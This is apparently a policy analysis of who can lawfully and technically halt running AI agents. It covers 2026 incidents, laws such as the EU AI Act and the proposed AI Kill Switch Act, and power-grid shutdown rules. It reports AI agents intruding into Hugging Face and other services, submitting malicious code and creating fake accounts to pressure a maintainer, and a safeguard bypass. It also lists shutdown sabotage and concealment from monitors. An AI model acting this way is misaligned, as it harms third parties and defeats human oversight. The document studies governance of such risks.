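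The email went to the address where the public reports security flaws, which staff checked once a day. That address was suitable for reporting a weakness in a website, but a company whose own agent had already exploited the weakness needed a phone number that somebody would answer at night.

### A British test that reached a real project

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards turned off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

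Here the provider and the deployer were different organisations. The institute had started the agent and could end the run, while Anthropic could have stopped serving the model. The maintainer could reject the code and block the accounts, but had no control over the agent behind them.

### The government order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Perez, the government cited national security but disclosed no specific finding.

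Only Anthropic could carry out the order. It had to do so within 90 minutes, according to a news headline that Perez cites, and it could not separate foreign users from Americans in any case. So it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms that had received Mythos 5 through a programme run with the government. It is unclear whether the government had the right to give the order, because the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

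Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The shutdown took at most an hour and a half, if the headline is right, but restoring access took nineteen days. Access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

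Of the year's major cases, this halt was the fastest and cut off the most uninvolved users. Both happened because it was carried out at the provider, which could stop service to all its customers at once and had no finer control ready. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationality beforehand, it could have complied without cutting off Americans, but it would have had to collect sensitive information about everyone. The government acted on what the models might help someone do, whereas at Hugging Face an intruder was already in the system.

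### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, with people as spectators, opened in January 2026. The security firm Wiz found about 1.5 million registered agents and some 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. The site did not limit registrations, so the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many were active.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, outside security researchers noticed that strangers could read its database, including the keys that agents used to log in. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. The site went offline for a time while its operator closed the gap and reset the keys, and the fixes that the security firm Wiz requested took only hours. The operator was clearly entitled to close its own site, but the shutdown cut off every agent, including those that nobody had tried to impersonate.

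Taking the site offline stopped the agents from meeting and posting there, but they ran on their owners' computers and could keep working elsewhere. To stop them altogether, somebody would have had to reach the 17,000 owners or the companies that supplied the models. Closing the site was enough to deal with the immediate problem, a leak of login keys.

### How many of these cases involved several vendors?

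| Case | Whose models | Who deployed the agents | Where the harm or risk arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and four other services |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | An Australian government agency |
| British test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | A public software project |
| Order of June 12 | Anthropic | Anthropic's customers | Wherever customers used the models |
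| Moltbook | Several vendors, as each owner chose | About 17,000 people | Moltbook |

Only Moltbook brought together agents built on different vendors' models in a shared environment. Its operator closed it because of a fault in the site's database, so the case provides little evidence about how to stop agents that cause harm by reacting to one another. Nothing in the 2026 record matches the glove orders, where three companies' agents together caused the damage even though each stayed within its limits.

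The Hugging Face attack comes closest to requiring the coordination needed to halt agents from different companies. The victim, the deployer and several outside services each held part of the evidence and controlled part of the halt. In Reid and colleagues' terms, OpenAI thought its agents were under singular governance when they were already acting in an open environment. But all the agents to be stopped were OpenAI's, and once it had connected them to the attack, it could shut them down without asking anyone. If the 700 agents had run on four vendors' models, Hugging Face would have had to wait for four companies to discover their part in the attack, and any one of them might have taken as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

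### What the incident database adds

These five cases are too few to generalise from, and they are the ones that made the news. Perez retained a larger sample of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was usually authority if the harm was informational, economic or societal, and technical capacity if the harm was physical or the system was agentic. Perez set the rules for classifying incidents in advance, and two language models applied them independently.

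Setting the rules beforehand kept him from adjusting them to suit his theory, and using two models guards against the quirks of either one. But both models could well make the same errors if they learned from much the same text. What was missing is also the hardest question for any coder, human or machine, because the answer often depends on who held an agent's credentials or what a contract allowed, and news reports rarely cover those details.

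The database probably biases the 80% upward, because it collects reported harms and an agent that somebody stops in time may never cause one. The sample also counts very different acts as "stopping", from taking down a deepfake to interrupting an agent that is still acting. The finding that agentic cases mostly lack technical means is therefore more relevant here than the overall rate.

The year's two OpenAI cases do not fit that finding well. On June 27 the company had the authority and the means to end the ExploitGym run, but its staff misjudged how serious the activity was. During the Medicare breach, nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia knew there was anything to stop. A stronger legal power or a better off switch would not have changed either outcome unless someone had also recognised the danger in time.

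## Who may lawfully order a halt today?

A company rarely needs a statute to stop its own agent. The hospital group can shut down its buying agent whenever it likes, and vendor A and the marketplace can normally suspend a customer under the terms the customer accepted. The law matters when someone wants to force another company to stop its agent. If the distributor refused to pause its selling agent, a health ministry trying to protect the clinic would need a rule that let it order a pause, and few countries have one.

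### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. He counted any provision that let an authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the means of halting.

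Of the seven laws, only the EU AI Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others apply to a service or to someone's use of it. Under the Californian law, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

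The total of forty includes thirteen separate American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement. If they were counted as one, as in Perez's table, the result would be seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas officials, for instance, must suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe to operate, so an agent that drives a truck may face a stronger stopping power than one that only makes truck bookings.

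The company policies in the survey deal mostly with models that are not yet in use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying development or withholding a release under certain conditions, but their frameworks include no commitment to stop a model that is already running. OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, predates the shutdown rules the company began writing after the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes further by requiring its developers to describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user, but it does not require them to build a way to do so.

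### The European Union

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The Act divides the power to stop these systems among several parties. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have many uses.

| Party | Duty or power | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build a high-risk system so that a human overseer can stop it | 14(4)(e) |
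| Deployer | Suspend its own use if that use may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | 26(5) |
| Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | 20 |
| National market surveillance authority | Make the operator correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, and act itself if the operator does not | 79 |
| European Commission | Make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 93 |

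Under article 14, the overseer must be able to use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. For a buying agent halfway through a purchase, it could mean cancelling or completing the order. The deployer chooses the overseer, and no public authority has the right to press the button.

The deployer must monitor a high-risk system against the provider's instructions, and suspend it if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used correctly. Perez objects that the regulated company itself decides whether that threshold has been crossed, and that it can't inspect the model to check. This criticism is fair for faults inside the model. But the deployer may be the best judge of faults that show up in its own business, such as the hospital group's full warehouse, which the group can see without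 access to vendor A's model.

Public authorities act more slowly. A market surveillance authority can give the operator of a non-compliant system up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. "Recall" includes disabling a system that deployers are already using, so an authority can halt a running agent, but only through its operator. A deadline in days suits a faulty product in a shop better than an agent that can place another order within minutes.

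The Commission's power over general-purpose models is stronger, because a provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission acts on a model's availability in the market, so an order to vendor A would affect far more than one hospital group's agent. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

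Not all of this applies yet. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed in August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the new dates, the requirement for a stop button, the deployer's duty to suspend and the provider's duty to correct do not yet apply. Perez gives August 2026 as the start of the national authorities' powers under article 82, but these powers will have little effect on high-risk systems until the duties apply.

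Buying gloves is probably not on the list of sensitive uses. If it isn't, the Act would not require the hospital group to suspend its buying agent, even after 2027.

### When another firm becomes the provider

The Act places the provider's duties on whichever company legally holds that role. Under article 25, another company takes on the role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so.

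Suppose a software reseller puts its own brand on vendor A's hiring agent. The reseller becomes the legal provider, although vendor A still runs the model. If the agent starts rejecting every applicant over fifty, the reseller must correct or withdraw it. Vendor A must give the reseller information and "reasonably expected technical access", but the Act ties this help mainly to conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules. The reseller has no clear right to make vendor A stop the model.

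Perez concludes that the duty to act can move to the party less able to stop the system. How much this matters depends on what the reseller controls. If it runs the program around the model, it can stop the agent's actions without vendor A's help. If it only sells access to a system that vendor A hosts, it can do little more than close its customers' accounts and ask vendor A to do the rest. The two companies can also divide the duties differently by contract, and vendor A keeps any duties it has as the provider of a general-purpose model.

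### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the broadest emergency power of the three. Under article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

But the same article only allows the science minister to recommend that developers install a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function that no developer was required to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no dedicated body, would work in an emergency. The provision dates from 2020, and Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement it. The new act also lets the minister order a company to end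 a violation, but only after an investigation.

Perez considers the division of responsibility in Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. The authority can also demand a suspension or recall when necessary, even if the company has not yet failed to act.

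Systems that were already running in Vietnam when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health care, education and finance. During that period, the authority can request the suspension of any such system it considers likely to cause serious harm. This lets it act earlier against an old system than against a new one, because article 12 applies only after a serious incident.

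China's rules mainly control information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. For services from abroad, the internet regulator can have other bodies apply technical measures, so it does not need the foreign company's cooperation.

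Since July 2026, a newer set of Chinese measures has required providers of AI services that imitate human companions to limit or stop the service and store the records if they discover a major security threat. Perez found no other stop provision in force that requires a company to preserve anything. But suspending a service has the same limits as vendor A's suspension at minute 0, because the customer's program can keep running.

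### The United States

No American AI law gives an official the power to halt a running system, according to Perez's survey of October 2026. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before wider release, but it explicitly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. California allows 15 days and New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But neither law gives the authority power to stop the model or specifies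 what it should do with the report.

The federal government has used other powers instead. Its June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they would be a poor fit for halting an American company's agent that harmed an American clinic.

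Courts can also order companies to act, as they have done against botnets. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms refuse to act. They studied requests to cut off electricity, but the same is probably true of a marketplace or cloud host that refuses to cooperate, since no AI statute covers either.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The act would apply to companies that sell access to very large AI systems. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from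 it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions annually.

Each company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event would qualify:

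- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and telemetry (technical records of how it ran), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and for review by a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not delay the halt.

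The duty to preserve records would help investigators after an incident, and most existing laws omit the check on compliance. However, Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system. It also requires an incident to have occurred, whereas a Korean agency can act on an imminent danger.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way.

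The bill would also require a company to report a covered incident within fifteen days of learning of it. If the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill does not require the company to warn the victim.

By October 5, eleven members had joined Lieu as cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The site listed no votes on the bill. Perez reports that the House referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

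### Other American proposals

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required a similar capability. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike H.R. 9917, the bill would have required some operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

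| Proposal | Who would decide on a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (California) | The developer, under conditions it set in advance | Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| PAUSE Act (California) | The chatbot's operator, after repeated signs that a user was in crisis | Not enacted |
| H.R. 9917 (Congress) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee, with no recorded vote by early October 2026 |
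| Newsom's order (California) | Not settled | Issued on September 18, 2026; experts are advising on recommendations |

Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's order revives parts of the bill he vetoed. Five days after issuing the order, he named four experts to advise on the recommendations it calls for. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), the state is considering whether to require companies to develop an emergency shutoff and accept independent verifiers on their premises. These deliberations do not require any company to build a shutoff or give any California official the power to order a halt.

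Other kill-switch bills before Congress include Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. Feldgoise and colleagues list both among recent proposals to require such switches, and neither had become law when they wrote in mid-November. Some proposals on their list would also let officials order the use of a switch. If a law only requires a company to have a switch, the company still decides whether to use it.

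### The argument over a government kill switch

Supporters of H.R. 9917 say that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. One endorsement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office also argues that companies that can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those that can't. The August article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and notes that a human who did the same might have committed a felony.

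The attack gives only limited support to the case for a public power to order a halt. OpenAI could already have stopped the agents, but its staff decided in June not to. A government order would have helped only if someone had told the government what was happening, and OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The bill would be more useful against a company that understood the danger and refused to act, but that did not happen in any of the year's major cases.

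H.R. 9917 names an official and a set of measures, so it answers some of the questions that Klaassen and Frazier accuse lawmakers of leaving open. It is weakest on when a halt would be justified. A coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission might count as a loss of control, even if it did no damage. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the secretary would decide what counts as proportionate, and courts could later review that judgment.

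Other critics fear that the switch itself would cause harm, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken America's lead in AI. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, which abandoned it after researchers found flaws and the public objected.

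The comparison with Clipper is only partly apt, because under H.R. 9917 the secretary would issue an order and the company would carry it out, without giving the government its own access to the company's systems. Providers can also already cut off all their customers, as Anthropic did in June. But a thief or dishonest employee who gained control of a provider's switch could cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model. Perez would therefore have companies authenticate every stop command and check the sender's authority, using controls that the agent cannot alter. The bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether systems could switch to backups, but the department would not have to require a backup.

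The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that superintelligences from the United States would overrun Britain anyway. On this view, a country gains little from the power to stop its own systems if the most dangerous ones run elsewhere. This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, but it is much weaker for an agent that disrupts a British marketplace, because the deployer, the marketplace and some of the servers may all be in Britain.

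The American bill has a similar gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In an interview that his office republished, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them. He called them a difficult problem because a developer cannot fix a model once others have their own copies. The bill would therefore not cover the freight firm's logistics agent on the marketplace, although the agent's cloud host could shut it down in seconds.

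Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for settling who should decide on a halt while neglecting how to carry it out. H.R. 9917 partly meets this criticism because it would require providers to maintain the means to stop their models. It would not require the same of the cloud hosts, networks and marketplaces that control other parts of an agent's activity.

### When several firms' agents are involved

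Perez found no law that provides for a halt at several points at once, and none that requires the firms sharing a deployment to help one another stop it. The EU AI Act comes closest to connecting these firms, by requiring a series of notifications. A deployer that suspends a high-risk system must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and a provider that corrects one must inform its distributors and deployers. These rules specify who is told about a problem and in what order, but they don't specify who acts first or require anyone to confirm that the whole system has stopped.

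Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The two sides could add a clause about emergency halts, but the Act does not require one. Such an agreement would not link the hospital group with the distributor either, because they only trade with each other and neither supplies a component of the other's agent.

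H.R. 9917 applies to one company at a time. If the glove orders somehow counted as a covered incident, the secretary could send separate halt orders to vendors A and B, if both were large enough, and each would confirm its own halt. Neither would have to find out what the other had done or what had happened to the glove order in the marketplace's queue. The marketplace could stop all three agents' glove trading in one step, but the bill would not apply to it unless it also sold access to a large enough AI system.

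The glove orders would probably not qualify, because nobody has died, the losses are far below $100 million, and each agent is pursuing the goal its deployer gave it. The Korean power would apply only if the shortage put patients in imminent danger. Even then, an agency could send its request to a developer, a provider or a user, and the law does not specify which of them should stop first.

If vendor A were American, the distributor Vietnamese and the freight firm Korean, officials in three countries would be working under different rules. After a serious incident, the Vietnamese authority might suspend the selling agent while the Korean agencies were still waiting for evidence of imminent harm and the American government had no AI-specific power to use. For now, the marketplace's membership terms are probably the quickest lawful way to stop all three agents, provided the terms allow it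 to pause trade when no member has broken a rule.

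## How do power grids decide who may disconnect whom?

A grid operator can cut off a factory that has paid its bills and caused no fault. The marketplace would need a similar right to pause the glove trade, because the hospital group, the distributor and the freight firm all kept within their limits. Electricity companies accept this power over them because their equipment works as a single machine. The North American system had nearly 3,500 utility organisations when the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) described it, and a mistake by one could black out another's customers within minutes.

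### Why a grid has only seconds

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce it as customers use it. Electricity also spreads along every available path, whoever owns the wires. If one company's line fails, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines, including neighbouring companies' lines.

Operators can tell from the current's frequency whether supply matches demand. North American generators turn in step and produce a current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the connected grid. Small dips are routine, and power stations correct them by raising their output. A large dip can damage turbines, so generators disconnect to prevent this, which makes the shortage worse.

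The operator can stop this spiral by load shedding, which means disconnecting blocks of customers until the remaining demand matches the supply. The grid can also break into islands, which are sections that run on their own generators. An island survives only if its supply and demand are nearly balanced when it separates, or if it can quickly shed enough load to balance them.

### Who gives the orders

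The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that settle who may instruct whom. It certifies the organisations in the top three rows of this table:

| Party | What it looks after | Whom it can instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | A wide region | All the parties below |
| Transmission operator | The high-voltage lines in its area | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers |
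| Balancing authority | The match between supply and demand in its area | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers |
| Generator operator | Power stations | None of the others |
| Distribution provider | Local networks | None of the others |

Under NERC's *Reliability Coordination*, a company must obey its coordinator's operating instruction unless it physically cannot, or unless obeying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It may not refuse because it would lose money or because it doubts the danger. A company that can't comply must tell the coordinator, which can then try something else. Companies keep recordings of their calls with the coordinator for 90 days so an auditor can check whether a refusal was justified.

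The duty also applies outside emergencies. An earlier version covered only "directives", but NERC widened it after federal regulators argued that instructions should bind at all times. A power station must therefore obey even if nobody has proved there is an emergency. By contrast, Korea's power to shut down AI depends on imminent harm to people, so a company could delay a shutdown by disputing whether the harm was imminent.

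Transmission operators and balancing authorities can instruct each other, and NERC's *Transmission Operations* lets them refuse on the same few grounds. A transmission operator must also help a neighbour that asks, if it can, but only after the neighbour has used its own comparable emergency procedures. On the marketplace, a similar rule would require the hospital group to throttle its own buying agent before it could ask the distributor to pause the selling agent.

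When coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires the one that identified it to draw up a plan and the other affected coordinators to carry it out, unless the plan would breach safety or legal requirements. This rule favours the more worried party, which is reasonable among a small number of certified organisations that don't compete with one another. On the marketplace, however, a distributor could use such a rule to stop a rival's agent during the rival's busiest week.

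### Relays that ask nobody

Some failures spread too fast for anyone to order a disconnection by phone. Protective relays measure the current, voltage or frequency where they are installed and open a switch when the reading crosses a value that engineers chose in advance. No one has to approve the disconnection when it happens.

In 2003, relays in New York and New England automatically began disconnecting customers when the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 Hz. If it kept falling, they disconnected more customers in steps. NERC required each region to be able to shed at least 25–30% of its load this way. The last step came just above 57.5 Hz, where generators' own protection would disconnect them. Customers were meant to be disconnected first because losing a generator deepens the power shortage.

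But a relay cannot detect why its reading has changed. A short circuit on a line causes high current and low voltage, and so can a heavy overload. If a relay responds to an overload as if it were a short circuit, it disconnects a line that could have kept working for a while, and the power moves to lines that may already be full.

Small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, pose a similar problem. A panel that disconnects whenever voltage or frequency leaves the normal range protects itself and the local network. But if thousands disconnect together, the grid loses supply when it is already unstable. Grid rules therefore require generators to "ride through" some disturbances by staying connected. Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of the European grid for about an hour in July 2021, and some customers lost power. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of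 Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU agency for energy regulators, concluded that keeping generators on local networks from disconnecting was essential to the system's security.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its alarm system failed at 14:14, and for about an hour and a half its control-room staff did not understand how much of their network they were losing. Three of their main lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The neighbouring utility AEP called about line trouble, and the operator of a nuclear plant called three times to report wild swings in voltage, but FirstEnergy's staff thought the fault was on somebody else's system.

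FirstEnergy had the authority to shed load, but it had no automatic scheme for doing so, could disconnect few customers remotely, and did not try to shed load manually. According to the task force, dropping 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the wider blackout. That was about 22% of the two cities' demand that afternoon, but only 2.4% of demand in the area the blackout eventually hit.

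MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, was in a weaker position. It oversaw 37 control areas and lacked some of the live data it needed to see the problem. It also lacked the necessary authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The task force still thought MISO should have told FirstEnergy to make its system safe. That seems a fair criticism of a coordinator, but MISO could not have enforced the order.

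At 16:05:57 another main line failed, and after that, nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

Relays both spread the failure and contained it. Relays on many of the lines that disconnected early treated overloads as short circuits, which sped up the cascade. Other relays cut the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, which separated the collapsing north-east from the grid to its south and west. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces became an island with nearly balanced supply and demand, and kept power.

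New York and Ontario fared worse, although their automatic schemes shed more than 18,000 megawatts of load between them. The owners of many generators had set protection for their own machines without coordinating it with the load shedding. Some generators disconnected before the load shedding could restore the balance, which together removed supply that the islands needed. Some were set to disconnect when the voltage fell to 90% of normal or even sooner. The task force saw no reason for any such setting above 80%.

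The same could happen with agents. If each freight firm on the marketplace programmed its logistics agent to stop when delivery times doubled, the trucks would stop running just when the hospitals needed them. Each firm's setting would look reasonable by itself, so somebody would have to compare the settings before the shortage began.

### Protecting the operator who cuts the power

An operator who sheds load knowingly harms some customers to prevent a larger harm that might never happen. If it works, the customers who lost power may think the outage was unnecessary. The task force therefore recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators, whether individuals or organisations, from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to state publicly that shedding load in this way does not mean the operator failed.

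Governments did less than this. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) found that some American state regulators had said informally that existing protection was adequate. The federal regulator would consider, case by case, utilities' proposals to limit their liability, and Canadian authorities said their existing laws were sufficient. The task force decided that no further action was necessary but warned that retaliation could still deter operators from acting in time.

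Immunity from lawsuits helps people who see a danger but hesitate to act. Alone, it would probably not have prevented the 2003 blackout, because FirstEnergy's staff did not realise they had an emergency. OpenAI's responders made a similar misjudgement on June 27, when they had both an alert and the power to stop the run. Immunity for halting agents would have to come with rules on who pays for a wrongful halt. It would be easier to justify if the marketplace had published its procedure beforehand, as is done for grids through the approved guidelines.

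Other changes after 2003 may have mattered more. NERC's standards had been voluntary, and no one was obliged to fix the weaknesses its audits found. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards compulsory in the United States, including for companies that belonged to no reliability organisation. MISO also invested in better monitoring and in its command authority over the control areas. Standards now require operators to tell their coordinator about any unplanned failure of monitoring equipment that lasts 30 minutes or more. This rule would have covered FirstEnergy's alarm failure, but its staff would first have had to notice the failure.

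### Two failures in Europe

On January 8, 2021, a malfunction at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia started a series of disconnections that split the continental European grid in two. The split happened at about 14:05, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) by PSE, the Polish grid operator. In the north-western part, the frequency fell from around Europe's normal 50 Hz to 49.74 Hz in about 15 seconds, then settled. Operators reconnected the two parts about an hour later.

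ENTSO-E (2021), the association of European grid operators, credits the operators' swift coordination with preventing any major effect on consumers. CEENERGYNEWS (2021), a trade publication, reports that they handled the event better than a similar split in November 2006, partly because the EU had since adopted binding rules. Both parts of the grid were also large, which helps a separated section absorb a shock. The separation was unplanned, and ACER's *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021* (2021) reports that the investigators still made 22 recommendations for preventing or limiting similar events.

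Automatic disconnections did far more damage on April 28, 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E (2026) published the final report of a 49-member panel, chaired by people from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and generators in Spain that cut their output or disconnected. Voltage rose rapidly, and generators disconnected one after another.

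Small solar installations probably contributed to the Iberian blackout. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a blog post about the report, says manufacturers' data showed that many solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, switched off because of high voltage. This can happen while the voltage on the main transmission lines is still within its limits, so an operator who watched only those lines could have missed the start of the blackout.

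Load shedding is also a poor remedy for high voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise voltage, so disconnecting customers can make the problem worse. The marketplace faces a similar risk if it relies on a single kind of halt. Suspending the buying agent would ease a shortage of gloves, but if selling agents were undercutting one another to get rid of stock, suspending a buyer would drive the price down further.

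### Texas and its data centres

A single data centre can use as much electricity as a town, and this has begun to test the older rules on whom to cut off. In June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Utility Dive, an energy news site, reports that large, non-critical users connected to the main Texas grid must accept cuts when the operator orders emergency load shedding.

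The compulsory part of Texas Senate Bill 6 covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Butler Snow in *Texas Legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. This part also directs the utility to confer with the customer where it can. Under a separate, voluntary scheme, customers of at least 75 megawatts can agree to cut their use or switch to backup generators with at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 positions Texas to better manage large electrical loads*.

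A company that builds a data centre in Texas now knows before it connects that it may lose power for the sake of other customers. A marketplace could put a similar condition in its terms for new members and let them volunteer for milder limits first.

The law would be of little use for stopping a dangerous agent. It takes effect when electricity is short, regardless of what a data centre's computers are doing, and a centre with its own generators may keep running through the cut. The law therefore does little to fill the gap Colgan and colleagues found in officials' power to cut off an escaped AI system.

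### How far the comparison holds

| | Power grid | The glove marketplace | Public websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | A certified coordinator | The marketplace company, if its terms allow | Each site, for its own pages only |
| Who has to obey | Registered companies | Members | No fixed group |
| What signals trouble | Frequency and voltage | Orders, prices and delivery times | No shared measurement |

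The comparison with power grids fits the marketplace best, because the marketplace has an operator and a list of members, while an open environment has neither. When the agents at Hugging Face used accounts on four other companies' services, no coordinator could instruct all five companies, and for days none of the companies knew whose agents these were.

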